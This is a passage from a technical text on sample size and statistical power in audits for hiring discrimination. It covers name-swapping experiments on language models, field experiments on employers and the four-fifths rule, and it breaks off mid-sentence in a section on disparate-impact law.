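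Partial pooling can also hide harm to a small group. If a group has only 20 trials and an observed rate of 30%, pooling keeps about 7% of the group's distance from the average and gives an estimate of 48.5%. That estimate is reasonable if the group resembles the others, but badly wrong if the system singles it out. Himmelreich and colleagues accept that Bayesian models of small groups, which usually pool in this way, may be more accurate than the raw rates. They object that such models do not allow the same statistical and ethical evaluation as a confidence interval. An auditor who uses partial pooling should therefore also report each group's raw rate and its interval.

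## Experiments on language models

Researchers have run name-swapping audits of language models with as few as ten résumés and as many as 361,000. Repeated prompts add little information, so the number of distinct profiles indicates an audit's precision better than the number of calls. Models go out of date quickly, and results for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and other models released before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest, though they still show what a given audit design can detect.

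### Ten to 24 profiles

Armstrong and colleagues collected 48,000 scores from GPT-3.5, but used only ten résumés. If the racial gap has a standard deviation of 1 point across résumés, the minimum detectable effect with ten résumés is about 0.9 points out of 100, close to the 1-point gaps they reported.

Morla and colleagues used about as few profiles, but tested mostly newer models. In June and August 2026 they collected 7,909 decisions for AgentFairBench from three Anthropic models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. Each profile appeared in six versions, under the names of white, Black or Hispanic men or women. The models judged job applications, loan applications and emergency patients. Some prompts asked for an immediate decision, while others told the model to reason first or to imagine a debate between two reviewers. The researchers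 tested each combination of model, task and instructions separately, for a total of 34 tests.

Four of the 34 remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. All four were in hiring, where the researchers had doubled the number of profiles from 12 to 24. With the original 12 profiles, none of the four was significant after correction. In all four, white men's names had the lowest average score, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group.

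Morla and colleagues simulated their test's power to detect a shift in one group's scores. They measured the shift in standard deviations of the noise between identical calls.

| Profiles | Replicates | Power, shift of 0.5 | Power, shift of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 33% | 77% |
| 12 | 3 | 48% | 92% |
| 24 | 2 | 66% | 98% |
| 36 (recommended) | 3 | 97% | over 97% |

In the four significant results, the group averages had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.31 on the same scale. A shift of about 0.4 to 0.8 in one group's average would produce that much spread. With 24 profiles, the test was very likely to detect the largest of these effects but had a roughly even chance of missing the smallest.

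The results for the two halves of the data look like those of an underpowered study. When Sonnet decided immediately, the uncorrected P value was 0.0043 for the first 12 profiles and 0.076 for the 12 new ones. The direction was more stable, as white men's names came last in both halves when the researchers pooled the data. This would happen by chance one time in 36 (P = 0.028), without correcting for the other patterns they looked at.

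Decisions were less informative than scores. In hiring, at most five of the 24 profiles received different decisions with white men's names and with another group's names, which is too few for the exact version of McNemar's test to reach significance. Sonnet again had the widest gap, advancing 50% of the applications with white men's names and 65% of those with Black women's.

Morla and colleagues have withdrawn other claims besides the ratio of 2.4 that they first interpreted as a disparity. In a later draft, they wrote that the hiring effects appeared at 24 profiles because the test reached conventional power there. Their simulation had assumed one call per version, although the test averages two or three. Once they corrected this error, power against a large shift crossed 80% well before 24 profiles, so they dropped the explanation. They also retracted a near-significant result (P = 0.063)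 about how often a model asked for more information on an applicant. Their code had kept only the last of each set of repeated calls, and nothing came close to significance when they included every call.

### Hundreds of applications

For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district through a public records request. They used the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview. GPT-3.5 rated each applicant from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated impact ratios at several cut-offs, much as a New York audit would.

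The result depended on the cut-off. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants if only a 5 counted as a pass, white applicants did better if a 4 was enough, and the groups were nearly equal at 3. The confidence intervals were wide. About 360 of the applicants were Black, 310 white and 80 Hispanic. If 23% of white applicants received a 5, roughly the share in the whole pool, the minimum detectable effect is about 9 percentage points for Black applicants and 15 points for Hispanic applicants, so their rates would have to be as low as 14% and 8% respectively for the audit to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

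The researchers then made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, changing the name, the pronouns and other details that might reveal the applicant's race or gender. This gave much clearer estimates from the same 801 people. Most of the models rated women slightly above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants slightly above white ones.

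The published study covers eleven models available by July 2024, so its results also describe past models. In its *Supplemental Material for “Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities”*, Gaebler and colleagues convert the rating gaps into differences of a few percentage points in the share of applicants hired, with the largest at the highest cut-offs. They had found that ratings of the same applicant varied by about 0.5 points between calls, and planned the study to detect differences of 0.1 points on the five-point scale. If the 0.5 points is a standard deviation, and a name affects every applicant equally, the design could detect differences of about 0.04 points for gender and 0.05 for race. With 20 names per group, the choice of names also mattered little, since a statistical model that treated names as a random sample gave much the same estimates.

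In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, Rozado (2026) asked 20 models to choose between two people in decisions such as who should get a promotion, a mortgage or a place at an elite university. Rozado gave the model each pair of documents twice, swapping the genders the second time. Across 23,983 choices, the models picked the woman 56.4% of the time, and the preference was significant for most individual models.

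Smaller preferences were hard to detect without pooling the models' results. In unfavourable scenarios, such as choosing whom to lay off or evict, the models picked the woman 48.7% of the time. The pooled result was statistically significant, but almost no single model's was. Each model made about 1,200 of these choices. If the choices are treated as independent, that is enough to reliably detect a preference only if it is at least 4 percentage points away from 50%, while the pooled set can detect one of 0.9 points. In the favourable scenarios, most models showed no significant difference by ethnicity, but the pooled data showed a very small one. However, a pooled figure describes the average of the 20 models, and an employer uses only one or two of them.

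Rozado's tests probably have less power than his design allows, because they ignore the pairing. If a model picks the same document both times, it has picked one woman and one man, and the two choices cancel. A paired analysis might have found some of the smaller preferences in individual models.

### Up to 2,500 pairs per test

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models released in 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models decided on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. A separate language model read a sample of the applications and suggested characteristics that might influence a decision, such as gender, ethnicity or formal writing. Another then wrote two versions of each application, one with the characteristic and one without. The tested models made 2.29 million decisions on these versions.

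The researchers were looking for biases that the models do not mention, so they discarded any characteristic that a model cited as a reason in more than 30% of the relevant responses. That left 52 significant effects, from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaging 3.4. All the gender effects favoured women and all the racial ones favoured minorities. Some of the 52 effects measure the same bias. Claude Sonnet 4's preference for women in hiring accounts for four of them, with estimates from 2.8 to 5.1 points, because the procedure tested gender in several ways.

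Each effect had to pass a significance level of between 0.03% and 0.16%, because of the number of characteristics tested. Arcuschin and colleagues give the minimum detectable effects for a discordance rate of 20%:

| Pairs | 5% level | 1% level | 0.1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.9 points | 10.8 points | 13.1 points |
| 400 | 6.3 points | 7.6 points | 9.2 points |
| 800 | 4.4 points | 5.4 points | 6.5 points |
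| 1,600 | 3.1 points | 3.8 points | 4.6 points |

The average reported effect, 3.4 points, is smaller than the 4.6 points that 1,600 pairs can reliably detect at the 0.1% level. The power to detect an effect of 3.4 points is about 40% at a discordance rate of 20%, and about 84% at a rate of 10%. Repeat runs suggest that the audit missed some effects of this size. When the researchers ran the loan task five times on one model with different random seeds, they found a gender effect every time but an ethnicity effect only twice.

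Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effects as lower bounds, because strict corrections suppress borderline findings. This is a good reason to think they missed some biases. But strict thresholds also exaggerate the effects that pass them, so the 3.4-point average is more likely to be too high than too low.

A third of the published confidence intervals include zero only because the method used to calculate them does not account for the pairing. Every effect was significant at the 0.16% level or stricter under McNemar's test, so each estimate lies at least 3.15 standard errors from zero. None of the 52 paired 95% intervals would therefore include zero. For example, GPT-4.1 approved loans for women 1.7 points more often, with a published interval of −0.9 to 4.2. The paired interval can be no wider than 0.6 to 2.8.

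The wording of the two versions is a more serious concern than the intervals. The researchers rejected 42% of the proposed characteristics because the rewriting also changed something else. They also regenerated the versions three times for nine characteristics and tested them on one model, Gemma 3 12B. The four characteristics that had been significant in the main study had an average effect of 1.6 points, while the five that had not been significant averaged 2.0. The largest effect, about 2.8 points, was for willingness to relocate, which had not been significant. In this range, statistical significance was a poor indicator of effect size.

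### Tens of thousands of profiles

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the largest recent test of yes-or-no decisions. They created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, for a total of 24,024 pairs, and gave one applicant in each pair a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Fourteen models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, each decided whether to invite every applicant to a phone interview.

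The paired formula gives the minimum detectable effect directly from the number of discordant pairs reported for each model. This minimum ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 points. The last column of the table shows the chance that an audit with 1,000 pairs (2,000 prompts) would have detected the same gap.

| Model and release date | Gap | Discordance rate | Minimum detectable effect | Power with 1,000 pairs |
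|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (May 2023) | 2.12 points for white names | 5.8% | 0.44 points | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) | 3.01 points for Black names | 15.2% | 0.70 points | 69% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (November 2025) | 0.40 points for Black names | 6.9% | 0.48 points | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (February 2026) | 1.04 points for Black names | 5.6% | 0.43 points | 29% |
| Gemma 4 31B (March 2026) | 0.67 points for Black names | 2.3% | 0.27 points | 29% |
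| GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) | 0.14 points for Black names, not significant | 7.4% | 0.49 points | 5% |
| GLM-5.1 (April 2026) | 1.60 points for Black names | 5.9% | 0.44 points | 55% |

Ten of the 14 gaps were significant, but two of those, for Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were not significant after a Bonferroni correction. An auditor with 1,000 pairs would have missed most of the gaps in the 2026 models. The four non-significant results are more informative than a small audit's would be. For GPT-5.4-mini, the 95% interval runs from 0.2 points in favour of white names to 0.5 points in favour of Black ones, which is consistent with only a small disparity in this task.

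Each advertisement appears in four pairs, so the pairs are not strictly independent. Gao and colleagues therefore resampled whole advertisements. The resulting intervals are almost exactly as wide as those from the simple paired formula, so the design effect here is close to 1.

They interpret their results as a reversal between model generations, from favouring white applicants to favouring Black ones. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black names, and the gender results shifted similarly towards women. But the older generation consists of a single model, GPT-3.5-turbo.

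An earlier experiment used even more profiles. For *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues recombined the contents of 25,000 real résumés for 20 entry-level jobs into about 361,000 fictitious ones. They gave each fictitious résumé a randomly chosen name signalling a Black or white man or woman. Five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then scored the résumés out of 100.

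VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers' own summary, gives the figures for GPT-3.5. Black women scored 0.38 points higher than white men, white women 0.22 points higher, and Black men 0.30 points lower. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80 (about 35% of applicants), Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to advance than white men, and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

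Detecting a 1.4-point disparity at that base rate takes about 18,000 independent résumés per group. An and colleagues had about 90,000 per group, enough to detect a disparity of 0.6 points. The sample was also large enough for them to examine race and gender together. Averaged over men and women, Black applicants scored only 0.07 points below white applicants, because a penalty for Black men and an advantage for Black women nearly cancelled out. An audit by race alone would therefore have found almost no disparity.

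### Opposite results from the same model

Chance cannot explain all the disagreements between these audits. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored women higher than men, while Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo invited men to interview 1.9 percentage points more often than women. Both experiments had far more trials than they needed to establish the direction of the difference. But OpenAI released several versions of the model under that name, and the tasks also differed. An and colleagues asked for a score, while Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no, and the model answered yes for 91% of applicants.

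Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked language models to estimate salaries from résumés. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They planned 1.49 million requests to five mostly older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and prompted each model to answer both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role. GPT-4o-mini's estimates were $899 higher for men on average, although in Gao and colleagues' experiment the same model had invited women to interview at a rate 1.9 percentage points higher than men.

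Part of the salary gap came from wording rather than names. The men's versions described the applicant with words such as "decisive", and the women's with words such as "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues varied the two separately on four models. Masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four of the eight, where they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. Attributing the whole gap between the original versions to gender cues in the name would have considerably overstated their effect.

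The amount of detail in the prompt matters too. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that simple instructions not to discriminate worked in bare prompts but stopped working once the prompt included realistic context about the employer. Keita and colleagues report that the gaps in interview rates then reached 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants. Arcuschin and colleagues, using the same résumés, put those gaps at 6 to 12 points and their own hiring effects at 3 to 5 points. They attribute their smaller effects to letting the models reason before answering.

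A small audit can detect gaps that large. At a discordance rate of 20%, about 440 pairs are enough to detect a gap of 6 percentage points, and about 110 are enough for 12 points. For gaps of this size, an auditor with a thousand prompts would gain more by making them resemble the employer's own prompts than by adding trials.

Some recent audits have found very little. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five current models, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

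### The designs compared

The table lists the experiments whose designs allow at least a rough estimate of the minimum detectable effect, ordered from the fewest distinct profiles to the most. Unless otherwise noted, the last column assumes 80% power and a single test at the 5% level.

| Experiment | Models | Distinct profiles | Calls | Effect found | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
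| Armstrong and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 10 | 48,000 | about 1 point out of 100 | 0.9 points, if the gap varies by 1 point between résumés |
| Morla and colleagues | 4, tested in 2026 | 12 to 24 per task | 7,909 | 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 | about 0.6 noise standard deviations with 24 profiles |
| Rozado, gender | 20, published January 2026 | about 600 pairs of documents per model | 23,983 | women chosen 56.4% of the time | 4 points from 50% for one model, 0.9 pooled |
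| Gaebler and colleagues | 11, up to July 2024 | 801 | about 70,000 | a few percentage points in hiring rates | 0.04 to 0.05 points on a five-point scale |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | 7, from 2025 | 766 to 2,500 per test | 2.29 million | 3.4 percentage points on average | 3.1 points with 1,600 pairs, or 4.6 at the 0.1% level |
| Gao and colleagues, race | 14, from 2023 to 2026 | 24,024 pairs | about 670,000 | from 2.1 points for white names to 3.0 for Black names | 0.3 to 0.7 points |
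| An and colleagues | 5, up to 2024 | about 361,000 | about 1.8 million | 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points | about 0.6 points |

### From tested prompts to real applicants

If decisions differ systematically between applications that are identical except for the name, the name caused the difference, though not necessarily through the race or gender it signals. Morla and colleagues asked two models where people with the names in their study were born. For the Hispanic names, one model gave a foreign birthplace in 70% of its answers and the other in 100%. A gap in decisions for those names might therefore reflect assumed immigration status as much as ethnicity.

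The conclusion also applies only to the prompts and profiles tested. Arcuschin and colleagues used one job description, for a software role, and they point out that a preference for women might be different if the job were nurse or chief executive.

Changing only the name also leaves out most of the ways real groups of applicants can differ. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from the 801 real applications and had GPT-3.5 rate them again. The impact ratios changed relatively little. A simple statistical model could still predict race and gender from the edited text almost as well as from the original, because work history and ways of speaking differ between groups. Most of any disparity in the original ratings therefore did not depend on the name. It could reflect real differences in qualifications, or GPT-3.5 could be undervaluing the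 kinds of experience more common in one group. Swapping names cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Gaebler and colleagues wrote the prompt and chose the cut-offs themselves. As far as they know, the school district was not using a language model to screen applicants. An employer's system may use a different model, add its own instructions, combine the score with other information, or pass the application to a recruiter who ignores the score. Any of these differences can enlarge or remove a name effect.

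An and colleagues extend their result to the whole US labour force, estimating that the biases could affect about 150,000 Black men and 820,000 white women even if employers used such tools only for entry-level jobs. The experiment measured the score gaps precisely, but the labour-force estimate also depends on how many employers use such a model, which prompts they give it and where they set the cut-off. An experiment on the model alone cannot measure these factors.

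## Field experiments on employers

Social scientists sent fictitious job applications to employers long before anyone submitted them to language models. Software auditors have adopted much of this method, including changing only the applicant's name, as well as the idea that a few thousand applications make a large study.

Gaddis (2018), in *Audit Studies*, dates this kind of research to the 1960s and distinguishes two forms. In an in-person audit, trained testers apply for jobs or homes. In a correspondence audit, now the more common form, the researcher sends written applications from fictitious applicants. In-person audits are expensive and usually rely on a few pairs of testers, so one badly matched pair can skew the result. One unusual résumé can do the same in an audit that uses only ten.

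### The best-known experiment

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered about 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They usually sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés, and in each pair they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They recorded which applicants the employer contacted for an interview.

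Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 résumés with White names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black names. The disparity is 3.2 percentage points and the impact ratio is 0.67. Under the formula for independent groups, detecting a disparity of this size with 80% power requires about 1,130 résumés per group. The experiment had more than twice that number, which gave it a power of about 98%.

The sample was large enough to detect the gap because the gap was wide and callbacks were rare, which keeps the variance low. Most gaps found in recent language models are smaller, and many models select a much larger share of applicants. The table gives the number of independent trials needed per group.

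| Disparity | Base rate of 9.65% | Base rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 points | 1,130 | 3,800 |
| 2 points | 3,100 | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 13,000 | 39,200 |

An unpaired audit with the same 4,870 résumés, run on a model that selects half of all applicants, would have a minimum detectable effect of 4.0 percentage points. That is larger than any racial gap Gao and colleagues found in 14 models.

Even in this experiment, the subgroups were too small for firm conclusions. The gap was 3.3 points for women and 3.0 for men, but only the women's gap was statistically significant (P = 0.0003, compared with 0.051 for men), because only about 1,100 of the résumés had men's names. If the true gap for men was 3.0 points, the chance of a significant result was about 50%. Among women applying for sales jobs, the gap was 1.5 points and far from significant (P = 0.35). Brauer, Day and Hammond, in *Do Employers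 "Walk the Talk" After All?*, recommend checking after a nonsignificant result whether the design could have detected an effect of plausible size. For women applying for sales jobs, this experiment had only about a 53% chance of detecting the 3.2-point gap found in the whole sample.

Bertrand and Mullainathan also report that a stronger résumé raised the callback rate by 2.3 points for white applicants and 0.5 points for Black applicants. The difference between these increases is 1.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.6 and a P value of about 0.25. When they instead predict résumé quality statistically, the difference is 3.2 points and the P value is about 0.10. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two increases only if the true difference was at least 4.4 points, which is larger than the racial gap in callback rates.

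### Pairing applications within an employer

Because each employer received résumés with both Black and white names, the results can also be analysed in matched sets. Employers treated the two groups equally for 1,166 advertisements, nearly always by calling nobody. They favoured white applicants for 111 and Black applicants for 46. Calculating the gap in callback rates within each advertisement lowers the gap's standard error from 0.78 to 0.62 percentage points and reduces the number of résumés needed per group from 1,130 to about 720.

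Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016), in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies*, calculate sample sizes for McNemar's test using an audit of how misdemeanour arrest records affect job applications. Power depends on how often an employer responds to both applicants or to neither, which they warn is hard to predict. They also cover two extensions that suit audits of software. Cochran's Q test compares more than two versions of the same application, such as one résumé under six names. The Stuart–Maxwell test handles more than two outcomes, such as reject, hold and interview.

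Paired applications may make an employer suspicious if they are too similar, so Gaddis notes that some researchers send only one to each employer. Two fictitious applicants for the same vacancy can also compete with each other, particularly if few other people apply, which can change the gap the researcher is trying to measure. Auditing a model that assesses each application separately avoids both problems, but if a model ranks applicants against one another, the fictitious ones can still compete.

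Four applications are also too few to reveal whether a particular employer discriminates. An employer that picked two of the four applicants at random would call back both white applicants and neither Black applicant one time in six. With eight applications, four random callbacks would all go to the four white applicants one time in 70. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) therefore uses the pattern across all employers to judge each one. It estimates that employers discriminated by race in at least half of the jobs in Bertrand and Mullainathan's data for which they called back one, two or three of the four applicants. The estimate does not identify which jobs these were.

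### A thousand applications per firm

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) designed the experiment in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* to study individual firms. They planned to send each firm 1,000 applications, eight for each of 125 entry-level jobs, with every job in a different county. The eight applications would form four pairs, each with one Black and one white name. Their registered plan, *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination* (2019), gave a minimum detectable effect of 0.4 points for the average gap across 100,000 applications.

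The researchers sent 83,643 applications to 108 firms, or about 774 per firm. This was fewer than planned because some vacancies closed early and some firms missed part of the experiment. Employers contacted 25.1% of the white applicants and 23.0% of the Black applicants within 30 days. After adjustment for other features of the applications, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.17.

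This gap is about two-thirds of the 2004 experiment's in percentage points, but much smaller in relative terms because the overall contact rate was much higher. The impact ratio is 0.92, which passes the four-fifths rule, while the 2004 ratio of 0.67 fails it. Detecting the smaller gap without pairing would take about 6,500 applications per group.

The experiment also shows directly how much pairing improves precision. Kline and colleagues balanced race within each job but assigned gender to each application independently. Both characteristics split the applications roughly in half, but the standard error was 0.17 points for race and 0.30 for gender. Estimating the gender gap as precisely as the racial gap would have taken about three times as many applications. Age was also unpaired, and the estimated penalty for applicants over 40 was 0.6 points, which was barely significant. If the true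 penalty is that size, an experiment with 83,643 applications had only about a 50% chance of detecting it.

### What one firm's applications could detect

Each firm can be treated as a separate audit. The table shows the standard error of the average gap, scaled to a single firm's sample size, and compares it with the standard error an unpaired design would have given.

| Applications to one firm | Design | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
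|---|---|---|---|
| 774 (average) | unpaired | 3.1 points | 8.7 points |
| 774 (average) | paired | 1.8 points | 4.9 points |
| 1,000 (planned) | unpaired | 2.7 points | 7.7 points |
| 1,000 (planned) | paired | 1.5 points | 4.3 points |

These figures are for a typical firm. Among the 23 firms whose results Kline and colleagues list individually, standard errors ranged from 1.4 to 2.5 points.

If a typical firm had the average gap of 2.1 points, the applications sent to it alone would produce a significant result only about 22% of the time. An estimate would have to be at least 3.4 points to be significant, well above the true gap. A thousand applications can therefore detect a very large bias at a firm but would usually miss an average one.

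Sending two applications to each of 500 jobs, instead of eight to each of 125, would have reduced the standard error only from about 1.5 to 1.4 points. Gaps differed between jobs with a standard deviation of about 7 points, but random variation in individual responses added more to the error.

### Separating real differences from noise

With standard errors this large, the 108 estimated gaps would vary widely even if every firm had the same true gap. In that case, the chi-squared statistic would average about 107. The actual value was 276.5, so the true gaps clearly differ across firms.

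To measure how much the gap varies between firms, Kline and colleagues had to remove the sampling variance from the spread of the estimates. They multiplied the gap at one job by the gap at another job in the same firm. Because the errors at the two jobs are independent, they cancel out on average, which leaves the square of the gap the jobs share. Averaging these products over all pairs of jobs gave a standard deviation between firms of 1.9 points for race.

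The calculation gave 1.7 points when repeated using only jobs from different periods, and 1.8 using only jobs in different states. The differences between firms therefore persist over time and across the country. The average gender gap was almost exactly zero, but its standard deviation between firms was 2.7 points, because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. An audit that pooled all the firms and reported only the average would have missed these gaps.

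Kline and colleagues then used partial pooling to adjust each firm's estimate. The largest gap shrank from 9.5 points to 8.4, and another shrank from 7.3 to 4.5. The usual formula, which assumes that true gaps follow a normal distribution, would have reduced the largest to about 5.5. They instead estimated the shape of the distribution from the data and found a long tail of firms with severe bias, which makes a gap of 9.5 points more believable. As a check, they used the first three rounds of applications to predict the firms' gaps in the last two. The predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the underlying gaps in those rounds.

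### Which firms they could identify

At the 5% level, 31 of the 108 firms had a significant gap against Black applicants in a one-sided test. About five would be expected by chance if no firm discriminated. To limit the share of false accusations, Kline and colleagues calculated a q-value for each firm, which is an estimate of the false discovery rate among all firms with a P value at least as low:

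q = P × π₀ / (share of firms with a P value this low or lower)

π₀ is the share of firms that do not discriminate, which the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure in effect sets to 1. Kline and colleagues estimated an upper limit on π₀ from the high P values, which come mostly from firms with no bias. If no firm discriminated, about 49 of the 108 would have P values above 0.55. About 19 did, so π₀ is at most about 19/49, or 39%.

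The 23rd firm on the list had a P value of 0.0257, so its q-value was 0.0257 × 0.39 / (23/108), or about 0.047. It was the last firm with a q-value below 5%, and about one of the 23 would be expected to be a false discovery. The next table compares this correction with others applied to the same P values.

| Method | Firms identified |
|---|---|
| No correction | 31 |
| q-value below 5% | 23 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | 15 |
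| Bonferroni at 5% | 2 |

The result is fairly robust to the estimate of π₀. The method still identifies 20 firms when π₀ is set to 60%, the upper end of its confidence interval. The count of 23 depends much more on the use of a one-sided test, since a two-sided test identifies only eight firms. Kline and colleagues justify the one-sided test with reasonable evidence, showing that the data contain no sign of any firm favouring Black applicants (P = 1.00).

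The researchers could identify only one firm that discriminated by gender, a clothing retailer that favoured women, although gender gaps varied more between firms than racial gaps did. They attribute this to the large share of firms with little or no gender bias. Another probable reason is that applications were not paired by gender, which left a typical firm's gender gap with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

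The 23 firms accounted for an estimated 37% of the contacts that Black applicants lost in the experiment. The 2022 paper did not name them. In *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), the same researchers named 97 of the employers and graded each one, with a measure of uncertainty.

### What applies to software

Pairing and using many names are at least as useful for auditing software as for auditing employers. Kline and colleagues used 19 first names for each combination of race and gender, and found no significant variation between names within a group. With about 1,100 applications per name, their test would miss a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between names roughly half the time. But because they used so many names, variation of that size would raise the standard error of the average racial gap only from 0.17 to about 0.3 points.

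Pooling also works for audits of automated systems, but only if the auditor tests many of them. The q-values and adjusted estimates for each firm relied on the results for the other 107. An auditor with a thousand trials on a single tool has no other results to pool, so the minimum detectable effects in the table for one firm still apply.

The limits on sample size in these experiments do not apply to audits of software. Bertrand and Mullainathan could apply only as fast as new vacancies appeared, and Kline and colleagues had to pause for five months during the pandemic. Researchers also have to keep employers from noticing the experiment, so they cannot send the same application to an employer repeatedly. A thousand applications per firm was an ambitious target for a field experiment, but there is no reason to consider it ambitious for software, because calls to a language model are cheap.

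At a large firm, many managers choose whom to contact. Even at the 23 firms, the data show only that at least 20% of jobs discriminated against Black names, so a firm's average may combine biased managers with fair ones. By contrast, a single model applies the same tendencies to every application it receives, at every employer that uses it with the same settings. A gap of half a point would hardly matter at one shop but could affect many people if thousands of employers used the same tool. This is a reason to look for smaller gaps in software than in firms.

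Field experiments also capture the whole process up to the first contact, including any software the employer uses. Of the 108 firms, 83 ran their applications through an outside hiring platform, and Kline and colleagues tested whether the platform explained the differences between firms. They attributed 0.1% of the variation in racial gaps to the platform, but this appears to be an arithmetic error, because the standard deviations they report (0.59 points between platforms and 1.85 between firms) imply about 10%. That is still far less than the 58% associated with industry. The result applies to the platforms of 2019 to 2021, before employers could screen applicants with today's language models.

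## Records of deployed systems and audits required by law

An auditor who works from a deployed system's records can't choose the number of cases or each group's share of them, because both depend on who applied. Researchers who send out fictitious applications decide how many to send and which names to put on them. Groups of real applicants may also differ in their qualifications, a problem that these field experiments avoid by assigning names at random.

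### Small groups in large pools

Suppose a tool selects 50% of one group and 40% of another. If the groups are equal in size, an auditor needs 770 applicants in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the disparity. The number needed rises steeply as the group with the lower rate becomes a smaller part of the pool.

| Share of the pool in the smaller group | Total applicants needed | Applicants in the smaller group |
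|---|---|---|
| 50% | 770 | 385 |
| 20% | about 1,190 | 237 |
| 10% | about 2,100 | 210 |
| 5% | about 3,970 | 199 |
| 2% | about 9,620 | 192 |

When one group is very large, the auditor knows its selection rate almost exactly, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. Even with unlimited applicants from the larger group, the auditor would need about 188 from the smaller one. The size of the smallest group is therefore a better guide to an audit's power than the total number of applicants. An employer with 1,000 applicants a year, 5% of them from the smaller group, would need about four years of records, during which the software could change several times.

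More records let an auditor estimate a disparity more precisely, but they do not show whether differences in qualifications caused it. Suppose a tool passes 70% of strong applicants and 30% of weak ones, whatever their group. If half of one group's applicants are strong but only a quarter of the other's are, the tool will select 50% of the first group and 40% of the second. The auditor can compare applicants of equal strength, but this will miss any bias in the measure of strength, such as a test that underrates one group.

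### The four-fifths rule as a statistical test

Rates of 50% and 40% give a long-run impact ratio of exactly 0.8. About half of all samples will therefore fall below the four-fifths threshold and half above it, however many applicants they include.

The four-fifths rule often produces false alarms when few people are selected. If two groups have 100 applicants each and the same long-run selection rate of 10%, a given group's observed rate has a 29% chance of being less than four-fifths of the other's. One group or the other will fail the rule in about 59% of samples. The table gives the chance for a given group at other sizes and rates.

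| Applicants per group | Both selected at 2% | Both selected at 10% | Both selected at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 29% | 6% |
| 500 | 30% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 24% | 5% | under 0.1% |

The rule has the opposite weakness in large samples. If a tool selects 50% of one group and 45% of another, and each group has 10,000 applicants, the disparity is about seven standard errors from zero, far too large to attribute to chance. The tool still passes, because the ratio is 0.9 and the rule allows any disparity smaller than a fifth of the highest selection rate.

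Some auditors flag a tool only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is also statistically significant. This removes most false alarms, but a tool with a true ratio of 0.8 still has at most about a 50% chance of being flagged. A confidence interval for the ratio is more informative. To calculate it, the auditor multiplies and divides the observed ratio by

exp( 1.96 × √[ (1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂) ] )

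For Firm 1, which hired 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.67 and the interval runs from 0.41 to 1.09. In the New York example with 1,390 men and 1,181 women, the ratio is 0.98 and the interval runs from 0.90 to 1.06. An audit of that size can show that a tool meets the four-fifths rule but cannot rule out a disparity of several points.

### What the guidelines and the courts ask for

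Four federal agencies wrote the four-fifths rule into the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. If a hiring test had an adverse impact, the employer had to show that the test was relevant to the job, which was technically difficult and expensive. As Raghavan and Kim point out, this gave employers a strong reason to keep their selection-rate ratios above 0.8.

The guidelines exempt very small samples and allow a ratio above 0.8 to count as adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. The makeup of the applicant pool also matters, because a recruitment drive can bring in many more applicants from a disadvantaged group and change its selection rate, and an employer's discriminatory conduct can discourage people from applying. The guidelines give no minimum detectable effect or target for power.

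Courts have developed most of the law on disparate impact, the legal term for a practice that is neutral on its face but disproportionately excludes a protected group. A case has three steps:

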